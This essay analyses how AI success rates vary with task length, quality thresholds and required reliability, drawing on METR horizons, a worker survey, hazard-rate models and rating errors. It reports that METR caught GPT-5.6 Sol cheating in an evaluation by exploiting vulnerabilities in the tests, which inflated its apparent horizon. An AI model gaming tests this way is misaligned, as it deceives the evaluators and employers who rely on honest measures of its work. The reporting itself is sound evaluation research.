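Task length is also useful for tracking large changes over many years. The success rate on a fixed set of tasks would be near zero for early systems and near 100% for late ones. METR (2026) points out that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly matters, because later systems reached hours and the long-run trend is about the same either way. ErnestScribbler tested how errors in the human times would affect the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would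 shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A feasible task length is much less useful for deciding which tasks to hand over, because when success rates vary as little with task length as they did in the survey, the AI often fails even at tasks far shorter than that length.

### One curve for 41 models

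The 100-hour figure comes from a curve that pools models as different as Llama 2 and GPT-5, so it doesn't describe any particular AI system. A 50% success rate on that curve may mean that one of these models usually succeeds where the other usually fails. The survey's appendix makes it possible to draw separate curves for older and newer models, and for models below and above 100 billion parameters. The table shows what these curves imply at the minimally sufficient and average thresholds.

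| Models | Success on a 2.75-hour task (7 / 8) | Feasible task length at 50% (7 / 8) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released 2023–24 | 55% / 44% | 14 hours / 21 minutes | 39-fold |
| Released 2025 | 64% / 53% | 333 hours / 9.4 hours | 36-fold |
| Smaller | 56% / 46% | 38 hours / 34 minutes | 68-fold |
| Larger | 64% / 54% | 195 hours / 8.9 hours | 22-fold |

The newer models succeed about nine percentage points more often than the older ones, but their feasible task length is more than twenty times as long, at 333 hours compared with 14. The pooled length of 100 hours describes neither group well. The longest figures in the table are extrapolated far beyond most of the survey's tasks, so the success rates are safer to compare.

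The reduction in feasible task length from one threshold to the next is about the same for old and new models, because the newer models' curves are higher but have almost the same slope. The reduction differs by model size because larger models have a steeper slope. Their advantage over smaller models is greatest on short tasks and shrinks as tasks get longer.

For large models from 2025, the survey's estimated success rate on the median task falls from 66% to 56% as the threshold rises, and the feasible task length falls from about 400 hours to 18 hours. That reduction in length is about 23-fold, close to the twentyfold one that Mertens and colleagues reported for the leading models of 2024. The fortyfold figure covers the whole mixture of models, so an employer using one of the stronger ones should expect a reduction closer to twentyfold. Even these stronger models do not routinely produce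 superior work, with a fitted success rate of only about 40% on five-minute tasks at a threshold of 9.

All these levels are from August 2025 or earlier. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that AI abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, and today's models would very probably score higher on the survey's tasks too. If their curves have only moved up, every feasible task length has grown, and superior work may now have a feasible length too. The reduction in task length from the minimally sufficient threshold to the average one would stay about the same, unless the newer models have also changed the slope of the curves or the distance between them.

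## How feasible task length shrinks as the required success rate rises

An employer can keep the quality threshold at "minimally sufficient" but require the AI to meet it 80% of the time instead of 50%. For the strongest models in the worker survey, this cuts the feasible task length from about seven months of full-time work to less than five minutes.

### The frontier models' curve

Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate equation to the survey's frontier models, meaning the best performers of each period. It uses 31,596 of the ratings and includes each model's release date. With *Y* for the years from January 2023 to the model's release and *T* for the human completion time in minutes, the equation is

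log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 · *Y* − 0.308 · log₁₀(*T*)

The survey's newest models came out in August 2025. At the start of that month *Y* is about 2.6, so the first two terms add up to 1.51. Solving for *T*, as in the previous section, gives these lengths:

| Required success rate | Log-odds | Feasible task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | about 1,300 hours |
| 60% | 0.41 | 63 hours |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 hours |
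| 80% | 1.39 | 2.5 minutes |

The last row is consistent with Mertens and colleagues' statement that the 80% length never exceeded about five minutes in the period they studied. A model released at the end of September 2025 would reach only four minutes. The version they fitted with a slope that could change over time gives similar results: 72 hours at 60%, 2.2 hours at 70% and 2 minutes at 80%.

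As with the quality threshold, the lengths differ so much because the curve is so flat. The middle 98% of the survey's tasks take between about 6 minutes and 120 hours, and the curve falls only from 78% to 58% over that range. An employer who requires a success rate below 58% can therefore use the AI for tasks of almost any length in the survey, and one who requires a rate above 78% can use it for almost none. The figures of 1,300 hours and 2.5 minutes are extrapolations, so "nearly all tasks" and "hardly any tasks" are better descriptions.

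Each further ten-point increase in the required success rate also shortens the feasible task length by a larger factor than the last. Going from 60% to 70% shortens it 27-fold, going from 70% to 80% shortens it 56-fold, and going from 80% to 90% would shorten it about 430-fold. The factor grows because the log-odds rise faster as the success rate approaches 100%.

### Raising both requirements at once

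The frontier equation covers only a quality threshold of 7. The next table varies both the quality threshold and the required success rate, using the survey's curves for large models released in 2025, some of which were not at the frontier. A dagger marks task lengths outside the range of 6 minutes to 120 hours.

| Quality threshold | 50% required | 60% required | 70% required | 80% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
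| Minimally sufficient | 400 hours† | 20 hours | 46 minutes | 50 seconds† |
| Average | 18 hours | 43 minutes | 77 seconds† | 1 second† |
| Superior | 6 seconds† | under 1 second† | under 1 second† | under 1 second† |

Only four of the twelve lengths are within the range, and they form two nearly equal pairs. The feasible length is 20 hours for minimally sufficient work at a 60% success rate and 18 hours for average work at 50%. It is 46 minutes for minimally sufficient work at 70% and 43 minutes for average work at 60%. Requiring average work instead of minimally sufficient work therefore shortens the feasible task length about as much as raising the required success rate by ten percentage points, because the curve for average work is about ten points lower.

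Raising both the required quality and the required success rate shortens feasible tasks more than raising either alone. Moving from minimally sufficient work at a 60% success rate to average work at 70% reduces the feasible length from 20 hours to little more than a minute.

The frontier models did somewhat better than this larger group. In the trend that Mertens and colleagues fitted, these models reached success rates of 50% for superior work and 80% for average work at some task length, but only after the second quarter of 2024.

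### A constant chance of failure

How much a higher required success rate shortens feasible tasks depends on why AI systems fail at long ones. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed the simplest theory in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his theory, every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human, carries the same risk of failure, however much of the task the AI has already done. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms also have a constant hazard rate, which is why they have a half-life.

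On this theory, an AI's 50% time horizon is its half-life. If it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it will succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord's explanation is that tasks are chains of steps, like those in the previous section, and the AI rarely recovers from a mistake.

The theory fixes the ratio between the feasible lengths at any two required rates. With λ for the hazard rate per minute, the probability of success on a task of length *T* is

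*p* = e^(−λ*T*)

Taking logarithms and solving for *T* gives the feasible length at a required rate *p*:

*T*ₚ = −ln(*p*) / λ

Dividing this by the length at 50% removes λ:

*T*ₚ / *T*₅₀ = ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

| Required success rate | Calculation | Share of the 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.223 / −0.693 | 0.32 |
| 90% | −0.105 / −0.693 | 0.15 |
| 99% | −0.01005 / −0.693 | 0.0145 |

An AI with a half-life of ten hours could therefore do tasks of 3.2 hours at an 80% success rate, 1.5 hours at 90% and about 9 minutes at 99%. These lengths are the same fractions of the half-life for weak and strong AIs, because λ cancels out. For example, an AI with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 51% chance (0.8³) of completing all three, so the task length it can manage at 80% is about a third of its half-life.

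### Which results fit the theory

Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six AI systems. Overall, the exponential curves matched the results about as well as METR's logistic curves, despite having one adjustable parameter instead of two.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon gives a sharper test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. It is lower for GPT-5, according to METR figures posted in *tdko's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2025), and lower still for Claude Opus 4.6, based on the estimates in METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions.

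| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 0.1 | 3.9 hours |

Some of this decline may come from how METR fits its curves. When METR rescored Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, which brings the ratio back to about a quarter. METR also predicted results on unseen tasks better when it gave all models the same slope, which would make the ratio the same for every model. But the failures on easy tasks were real, and they matter most to an employer who needs a high success rate.

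People do not fit the theory of a constant hazard rate either. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. Under the theory, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would have been about 6%, but it was above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter, κ, that lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1, in which case an AI that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. Leading models were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at 0.37.

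This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that AI systems do better than the theory predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Raising the shares in the earlier table to the power 1/κ adjusts them for the declining hazard rate. With a κ of 0.6, the 80% length becomes 0.15 of the 50% length, the 90% length 0.04 and the 99% length 0.0009. The AI with a ten-hour horizon could then do tasks of an hour and a half at an 80% success rate, 26 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%.

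As Ord pointed out in the original paper, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard rate even if the AI doesn't get more careful or correct its mistakes. Suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate on each. It succeeds on about 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks. A single constant hazard rate that gave 75% at one hour would give only about 5% at ten. At ten hours, the AI fails nearly all the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes are on the easy ones.

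The worker survey fits the constant-hazard theory worst. Under the theory, lowering the required success rate from 70% to 60% should make the feasible task 43% longer, but on the frontier models' curve the task becomes 27 times as long. A Weibull curve through the same two points would need a κ of about 0.11, far below anything Hamilton found. This suggests that most failures in the survey have little to do with task length, which is a more natural reading than the literal one, that nearly all failures happen in the first moments of the task. Mertens and colleagues also found a similarly weak effect of length when they fitted a Weibull-type curve to all their ratings, so their choice of a logistic curve does not explain the weak effect.

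The choice of curve fitted to METR's data has little effect on the estimated time horizon at a 50% or 80% success rate, but a large effect at 99%. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 models, and each fitted better on seven. Ord says the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. He considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, but calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

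More tests could settle the matter, but Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks. Even at a 99% requirement, where an AI fails about once in a hundred tasks, a single faulty task in a set of a hundred could double its apparent failure rate. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly for this reason and partly because it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time.

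### METR's horizons for 2026 models

Even the 50% horizon has become hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. A progress report by METR (2026) describes even the enlarged collection of 228 tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already succeed on most of it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of those tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the 50% horizons of the best models are based on very few results.

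The 80% horizon, by contrast, falls among shorter tasks, of which METR has plenty, but a few odd failures on easy tasks can lower it a lot. When METR tried several other reasonable curves, the 50% horizon for recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. Errors in the human times probably also make the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. METR's rough correction for these errors lowers the 50% horizon by about 30% and raises the 80% horizon by about 20%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore probably shortens the horizon by less than the factor of about twelve that METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply.

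When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. The cheating included exploiting vulnerabilities in the tests. The model's horizon depends on how METR counts attempts to cheat. Tabbit (2026) lists the confidence intervals.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
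|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none listed |

METR considers none of the three figures robust. The first and last differ by a factor of at least 24 because they apply different definitions of success, and so different quality thresholds, to the same work by the model. A company that wants working software would normally prefer the strictest count, since an AI that gets a passing mark by exploiting the test has not done the job.

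For earlier models, the 80% horizon was 0.1 to 0.25 times the 50% horizon. Faisal put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week, so if the same ratios apply, its 80% horizon would be four to ten hours. This is a rough guess, since the new tasks in METR's November 2026 update may give a different ratio.

### Success across tasks and success on repeated attempts

An AI system with a 60% success rate might have a 60% chance of succeeding at each task, or it might always succeed at six tasks out of ten and always fail at the other four. The feasible task length would be the same in both cases, because researchers calculate it from the average success rate.

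The two systems differ only when the employer retries failed tasks. A second attempt raises the first system's completion rate to 84%, and a third raises it to 94%. The second system's rate stays at 60% however many times the employer tries.

Real systems are somewhere in between. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5's results split evenly between sure successes, sure failures and mixed results. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%. A second attempt would raise this to 58% and a third to 62.5%, but further attempts could not raise it above 67%, because a third of the tasks are beyond it. If the attempts were independent, like coin tosses, two would give 75% and three 87.5%.

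The size of the benefit depends on the correlation between attempts at the same task. With *p* for the success rate and ρ for the correlation, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)² − ρ · *p* · (1 − *p*)

At a success rate of 60%, this gives 84% if the correlation is zero, 72% if it is 0.5 and 60% if it is 1. Part of the correlation arises because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian's model of METR's data allows for further correlation, because an AI may be better or worse at a particular task than its general ability and the task's general difficulty would predict.

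METR can study this because it runs each model on the same task several times, typically six or eight. In the worker survey, each model wrote only one response to each task instance, so the survey's 60% success rate is compatible with either kind of system. The ratings don't show how much a second attempt would have helped.

Trying again also helps only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. A programmer can run a test on five versions of a piece of code and keep the one that passes. A manager who asks for five versions of a report has to read them all, and may need to check the figures in each.

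When an AI's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, an employer gains more by identifying those tasks. Suppose the AI always writes acceptable shift schedules and never writes acceptable safety plans. If the employer gives it only the schedules and has a person write the plans, the AI's success rate on the work it receives rises to 100%, even though the AI hasn't improved. If every schedule and every plan has the same 60% chance of success, the employer can't sort the work this way and has to check everything.

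## How far the ratings and the flat curve can be trusted

The forty-fold drop in feasible task length when the standard rises from minimally sufficient to average work depends on how flat the survey's curve is. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27, compared with −1.08 for METR's 2025 data. If errors in the survey made its curve look flatter than it is, stricter grading shortens feasible tasks by a factor of less than forty.

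### Rising tides and crashing waves

Steep and flat curves suggest different ways AI could take over work. On a steep curve, an AI nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones, so each better model suddenly makes a band of longer tasks feasible. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. On a flat curve, each better model succeeds somewhat more often at tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide.

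Suppose two AI systems each succeed at half of all one-hour tasks, and both then improve by 1.08 in log-odds.

| Slope | 6-minute tasks | 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −1.08 | 75% → 90% | 25% → 50% |
| −0.27 | 57% → 79% | 43% → 69% |

With the steeper slope, long tasks gain much more than short ones. With the flatter slope, the gains are nearly equal.

Even a slope of −1.08 is fairly gentle, and METR's curves for single models are steeper. The slope of a model's curve is −1.39 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon. The horizons in the previous section imply slopes of −2.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, −1.9 for GPT-5 and about −1.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The −1.08 slope is probably flatter because it comes from a single curve for systems as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

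Pooling could have flattened the survey's curve in the same way, so Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each model. Most of these curves were no steeper than the pooled one, and the few that were steeper were still much flatter than METR's. For single models, the two studies' slopes therefore differ by more than the fourfold gap between −0.27 and −1.08.

### A chain of steps that can each be fatal

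Mertens and colleagues offer a model of why AI fails more often at longer tasks. A task contains some number of critical steps, *N*, that depend on one another, and a fatal mistake in any of them makes the result unacceptable. The number of critical steps grows with the task's length *T*:

*N* = *N*₀ · *T*^γ

A task that is ten times longer has ten times as many critical steps if γ is 1, but only 1.8 times as many if γ is 0.25.

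The AI gets through *B* steps before its first fatal mistake, and it succeeds if *B* is at least *N*. *B* varies from one attempt to the next. If its logarithm follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with spread σ, the success rate follows a logistic curve with the slope

β = −γ / σ

A curve can therefore be flat because longer tasks have few extra critical steps (a small γ) or because the AI's results vary widely for other reasons (a large σ). If γ were 1, the survey's slope would require a σ of 3.7. The AI would then complete more than 100 million times as many steps in a fairly good attempt (the 75th percentile) as in a fairly bad one (the 25th). No AI is that erratic, so in this model longer survey tasks must have few extra critical steps. This is believable for some tasks, such as a nine-month training program for future supervisors, where a poor choice of mentors does not ruin the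 budget. In debugging, by contrast, one wrong assumption can waste a day's work.

But σ also includes everything else that makes one response pass and another fail, such as differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and in strictness between raters. The slope alone cannot separate these from γ. Mertens and colleagues say their results do not depend on the chain-of-steps interpretation.

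Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord's point about mixtures of easy and hard tasks applies to such curves. Any logistic curve with a slope between zero and about −2.3 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or from tasks whose hazard rates rise as the AI works. The survey's curve and METR's pooled curve are both in this range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of math puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape, not an account of how AI reasoning breaks down.

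### Differences between kinds of work

Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to each of 22 job families. These are some of the results at a quality threshold of 7:

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
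| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5,235 | 64.9% | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In eleven families, the success rate clearly falls as tasks get longer, with slopes from −0.14 to −0.39. In the other eleven, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but this does not show that length is irrelevant. The legal slope, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.47. Among these eleven, only the healthcare practitioner family has enough ratings to show that the curve is close to flat.

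The evidence that slopes differ between families is weak. If all 22 families had the same slope, about −0.19, sampling error alone would produce a spread at least as wide as the observed one about one time in nine. Mertens and colleagues nevertheless say that the slopes differ sharply, and they attribute this to how strongly the steps in each kind of work depend on one another. The table gives employers little reason to conclude that long tasks are riskier to give to AI in personal care than in law.

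The slopes for the job families are good evidence that the survey's curves are flatter than METR's. Even after subtracting two standard errors from each slope, none comes close to METR's −1.08. This includes computer and mathematical work, the family most like METR's own tasks, so the kind of occupation does not explain the disagreement. The cause may be how the researchers posed, timed or graded the tasks.

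Differences between occupations also account for part of the pooled slope. Architecture and engineering tasks are long (21 hours on average) and AI's success rate on them is low, while healthcare support tasks are short (1.3 hours) and its success rate is high. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope shrank from −0.27 to −0.17, which means AI's success rate is only about four percentage points lower on a task ten times longer.

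### Errors in the reported times

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. One was that the shortest tasks in METR's collection make its curve steeper. Leaving them out changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99.

Another was that the survey's task times are wrong, since each is one worker's estimate. If some two-hour tasks are labeled as ten hours and some ten-hour tasks as two, the labels mix easy and hard tasks, and the success rate appears to depend less on length than it really does.

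*Rising Tides*, a Substack critique of the April release, questions some of the estimates. It argues that a week is much too long for designing the supervisors' training program, and that the tutoring plan, rated at 30 minutes, is too complex for the details given.

Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation to see how much error in the reported times would produce a curve this flat. They gave the survey's tasks METR's slope, then added random errors to the times until the slope flattened to −0.27. This took a median error of a factor of 5.5, meaning that half of the reported times were too long or too short by at least that much. They consider errors this large implausible, but acknowledge that smaller ones may have flattened the curve somewhat.

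The simulation overestimates how large the errors must be to flatten the curve, because it treats the reported times as correct before adding errors. If the reported times already contain errors, the true times must be less spread out, and smaller errors are enough to flatten the curve. The middle 80% of the reported times run from half an hour to 25 hours. With the spread of reported times held fixed, a median error of a factor of about 2.4 would turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27.

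METR found errors nearly this large when it compared its own staff's time estimates with measured times. 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four, which implies a median error of a factor of about two. If the survey's workers estimate equally well, the true slope is about −0.5 instead of −0.27. Raising the quality threshold from minimally sufficient to average would then shorten the tasks AI can do by a factor of about seven instead of forty.

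Workers may know their own tasks better than METR's staff knew theirs, which would make the correction smaller. Reading the AI's responses does not seem to have distorted the time estimates, since the slope was nearly the same for estimates given before reading (−0.26) and after (−0.27).

### Mistaken verdicts

The simulation does not cover errors in the ratings themselves. Mertens and colleagues write that noise from judging only the final output is unlikely to bias their estimates much, but they fit their curves to pass or fail verdicts, and errors in these do not average out. Their claim would be right if they had fitted a straight line to the scores and the raters were sometimes a point too high and sometimes a point too low. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularization* (2021) includes a proof that, under mild assumptions, mislabelled outcomes always make logistic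 regression underestimate the slope.

The simplest case is one in which raters give the wrong verdict equally often on good and bad work. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) calls this the constant-mislabel model. With ε for the share of wrong verdicts and *p* for the true success rate, the observed success rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε) · *p*

The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical AI system with METR's slope of −1.08 and a true success rate of 60% on 2.75-hour tasks.

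| Human completion time | No wrong verdicts | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 82% | 76% | 69% |
| 2.75 hours | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| 40 hours | 30% | 34% | 38% |

The success rate falls by 52 percentage points between the shortest and longest tasks when every verdict is correct, but by only 31 when 20% of verdicts are wrong. At that error rate, a perfect AI would appear to succeed 80% of the time, and one that always fails would appear to succeed 20% of the time.

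If raters make mistakes equally often at every task length, wrong verdicts alone cannot explain why the survey's curve is so much flatter than METR's. About a third of the verdicts would have to be wrong to flatten the curve that much, and then no observed success rate could exceed about 68%. But the leading models' fitted success rate on six-minute tasks was 78%, so at most 22% of the verdicts can be wrong.

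The actual share is unknown, because almost no response had a second rater. A rough comparison is GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, where expert graders agreed about 71% of the time. Two independent graders who were each wrong 18% of the time would agree about that often. GDPval's graders compared pieces of work instead of applying a pass mark, so their error rate may not carry over. If the survey's raters had the same error rate, its slope of −0.27 would correspond to a true slope of about −0.45. Correcting for errors in the reported times as well would steepen it to about −0.8.

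Together, the two kinds of error could therefore explain most of the gap between −0.27 and −1.08. They would not explain the gap between the survey's curve and METR's single-model curves, which have slopes of −1.3 to −2.3. Success on the survey's tasks probably depends on length more than the published curve suggests, but less than success on METR's tasks does.

The ratings contain some evidence of noise. About 41% came from participants who had failed one of the four attention checks, and these participants saw less difference between old and new models. Each later year of release raised the log-odds of passing by 0.34 in their ratings, compared with 0.41 in the ratings of participants who had passed every check. Random verdicts would shrink the difference in this way. The slope for task length was about −0.27 in both groups, which is mildly reassuring, but the estimates are too imprecise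 to rule out that carelessness also flattened the length curve by a fifth.

The order in which participants saw the responses mattered more. The slope was −0.36 with the fixed order and −0.24 with the random one, a difference of about three standard errors. The random order is the better design, so this result is not evidence that the true curve is steeper, but it shows that a detail of the survey can change the slope by a third.

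### What mistaken verdicts do to feasible task length

If raters are as likely to pass a bad response as to fail a good one, a true success rate of 50% still appears as 50%, because the errors cancel out. The curve therefore crosses 50% at the same point, so this kind of error would not undermine the forty-fold reduction, although errors in the reported times would.

At higher required success rates, the same mistakes make the AI look worse than it is. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, an AI with a true success rate of 80% appears to succeed 74% of the time. On the frontier models' curve for August 2025, the feasible task length is 2.5 minutes at 80% but about half an hour at 74%. The very short lengths at high required rates may therefore partly reflect raters' mistakes.

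The effect is different if raters make mistakes in only one direction. If they pass one in five unacceptable responses but never fail an acceptable one, a true success rate of 50% appears as 60%. The pooled curve for minimally sufficient work crosses 60% at about three hours, so the true feasible task length at a required success rate of 50% would be about three hours rather than 100 hours.

### Were the raters too lenient?

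Constant leniency could not produce the flat slope by itself. For it to do so, raters would have to pass more than half of all unacceptable responses, and the true success rate on the median task would be only about 15%.

A more plausible concern is that raters were more lenient with long tasks. *Rising Tides* suggests that fatigue or charity may have flattened the curve in this way. If raters made no mistakes on 15-minute tasks but passed one in five unacceptable responses to 40-hour tasks, the true success rate on the long tasks would be 41% instead of 53%, and the slope would be about −0.5. The survey's published checks don't test for this leniency.

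One reason to expect this is that raters in the survey judged the responses without using them. A wrong price on a restaurant bill is visible on the page, but a flaw in a nine-month training program may not appear until someone runs it.

One of the survey's sample responses shows how this can matter. The task was to design a session teaching 25 employees to use a new login system, and the prompt asked for a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. In the response that Mertens and colleagues present as bad, the AI wrote only headings for the guide and quiz. The response they present as good gave much more detail on the session, but it told the trainer to share links to the guide and quiz without writing either. A rater could reasonably prefer the second response, but a trainer who relied on it would find out on the day that the guide and quiz did not exist.

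Ratings also varied with the rater's age. After accounting for task length, education, income and other characteristics, Mertens and colleagues found that each additional year of a participant's age raised the log-odds of passing a response by 0.006. Over 40 years, this adds up to about six percentage points, nearly as large as the effect of making a task ten times longer. The participants' ages should not affect the quality of the responses, so older participants probably applied lower standards.

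*Rising Tides* also argues that participants probably guessed that an AI had written the responses, since Prolific advertises its services to AI developers. This suspicion could have made them stricter or more generous. The effect would have changed the average success rate, but not the slope, unless it varied with task length.

### No human work on the same scale

The survey's raters scored only AI responses. The definition of an 8 refers to an average worker, but the raters didn't receive an average worker's response to the same prompt, so they had to compare the AI's work with what they remembered of their colleagues' work or their own.

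The AI's 60% success rate is hard to interpret without a human score. The AI would be well behind experienced workers if the raters would have passed 75% of what those workers wrote for these prompts, but level with them if the raters would have passed only 60%.

The 49.7% success rate for average work is also hard to interpret. If workers' responses were spread evenly around the average, at least half of them should score 8 or higher. The survey's AI systems, which include some as weak as Llama 2, nearly matched that rate. They may have been close to average on these prompts, raters may have given an 8 to any competent response, or the prompts may have favoured AI by supplying facts that workers normally have to find themselves.

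Rating human responses would also have helped to measure the raters' mistakes. If raters had rejected a fifth of the work that real managers had accepted, researchers could have adjusted the AI's scores to account for this. METR took this approach when it asked software maintainers to review AI-written code. It also had them review human-written code that had already passed review. GDPval's graders compare AI output directly with a professional's.

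People may also produce acceptable first drafts less often as tasks get longer. If their success rate fell faster than the AI's, the AI's advantage over people would be greatest on long tasks, even though it failed more often on those than on short ones.

### Short prompts and short answers

Real long tasks often come with long documents, many files or a large body of code. The 150-word limit on task instances may have removed this source of difficulty for AI.

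Zhao tested the effect of longer material with chains of simple arithmetic. At each step, the AI model Qwen3-8B had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from another. Each of 100 chains came in a 24-step and a 48-step version, and the first 24 steps were identical. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one.

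In a follow-up with new chains, Zhao gave the model the longer lists but asked only for the first 24 results. Most of the drop remained, so the longer lists caused more of it than the request for more answers did. On a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop. Both models were small and the task was artificial, but they did worse on identical steps when the prompt was only slightly longer. The survey's week-long tasks did not have longer prompts than its one-hour tasks.

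The 700-word limit on answers could have made the curve steeper or flatter. Mertens and colleagues argue that the limit would hurt the AI most on long tasks, which need longer answers, so without it the curve would be even flatter. They report that 84% of the responses were under 600 words, so the limit usually did not constrain the answers.

However, the long tasks may also have been easier because they required only a short answer. The person who estimated a week for the supervisors' training program was probably including meetings, research and several drafts, while the AI had to write only an outline. If the written part of a 40-hour task would take a person three hours, the survey's tasks would range from 15 minutes to three hours, a twelvefold increase instead of the 160-fold increase in the reported times. The same drop in the success rate over this smaller range would make the slope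 about twice as steep.

This error is systematic, so neither the paper's simulation nor the correction for misjudged times accounts for it. It may also explain why the curve for computer work is so flat. An AI that describes a system in 700 words, unlike a programmer who spends a week on it, doesn't have to make all the parts run together.

METR's steeper curve also has limits. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and unrealistic, and says METR based its human times on a small and biased sample of people. Most of METR's tasks have definite right answers, which reduces grading errors but leaves out much of the work the survey covers. An employer should therefore not assume that METR's slope applies to reports, schedules and training plans.

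Flat results also occur on benchmarks whose scoring doesn't depend on raters' opinions. One is OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between price and AI success. The METR researcher who wrote the note did not know why.

Nguyen and Fithian interpret the survey's flat curve as a sign that human time poorly predicts AI success on this kind of work. The tasks may still differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI, but for reasons that have little to do with how long they take a person. If so, an employer would learn more from testing the AI on a sample of each kind of task than from sorting the tasks by length.

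## Passing the tests versus being accepted by a maintainer

Raters in the worker survey had to imagine how a manager would judge the work, and they saw no human work for comparison. Software allows a better-controlled experiment because open-source projects publish each problem, the human solution and the accompanying tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, March 2026), Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush asked people who run the projects whether they would accept AI-written code that had passed automated tests. The AI systems' average success rate was about 24 percentage points lower by this standard than by the tests.

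### Two standards for the same code

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change to its code, called a pull request, reject it or ask for improvements. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that people solved through pull requests in 12 of these projects. The AI gets the problem description and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. According to Epoch AI, a program then runs two sets of tests. One set failed on the old code and should now pass, and the other passed on the old code and should still pass.

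Tests check only the behaviour their author thought of, while maintainers also care about what happens when someone edits the code later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a project where the AI had to send all warning messages through one new function. For multi-line warnings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. Under the task's criteria, this was enough to block the change.

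### How the maintainers reviewed the code

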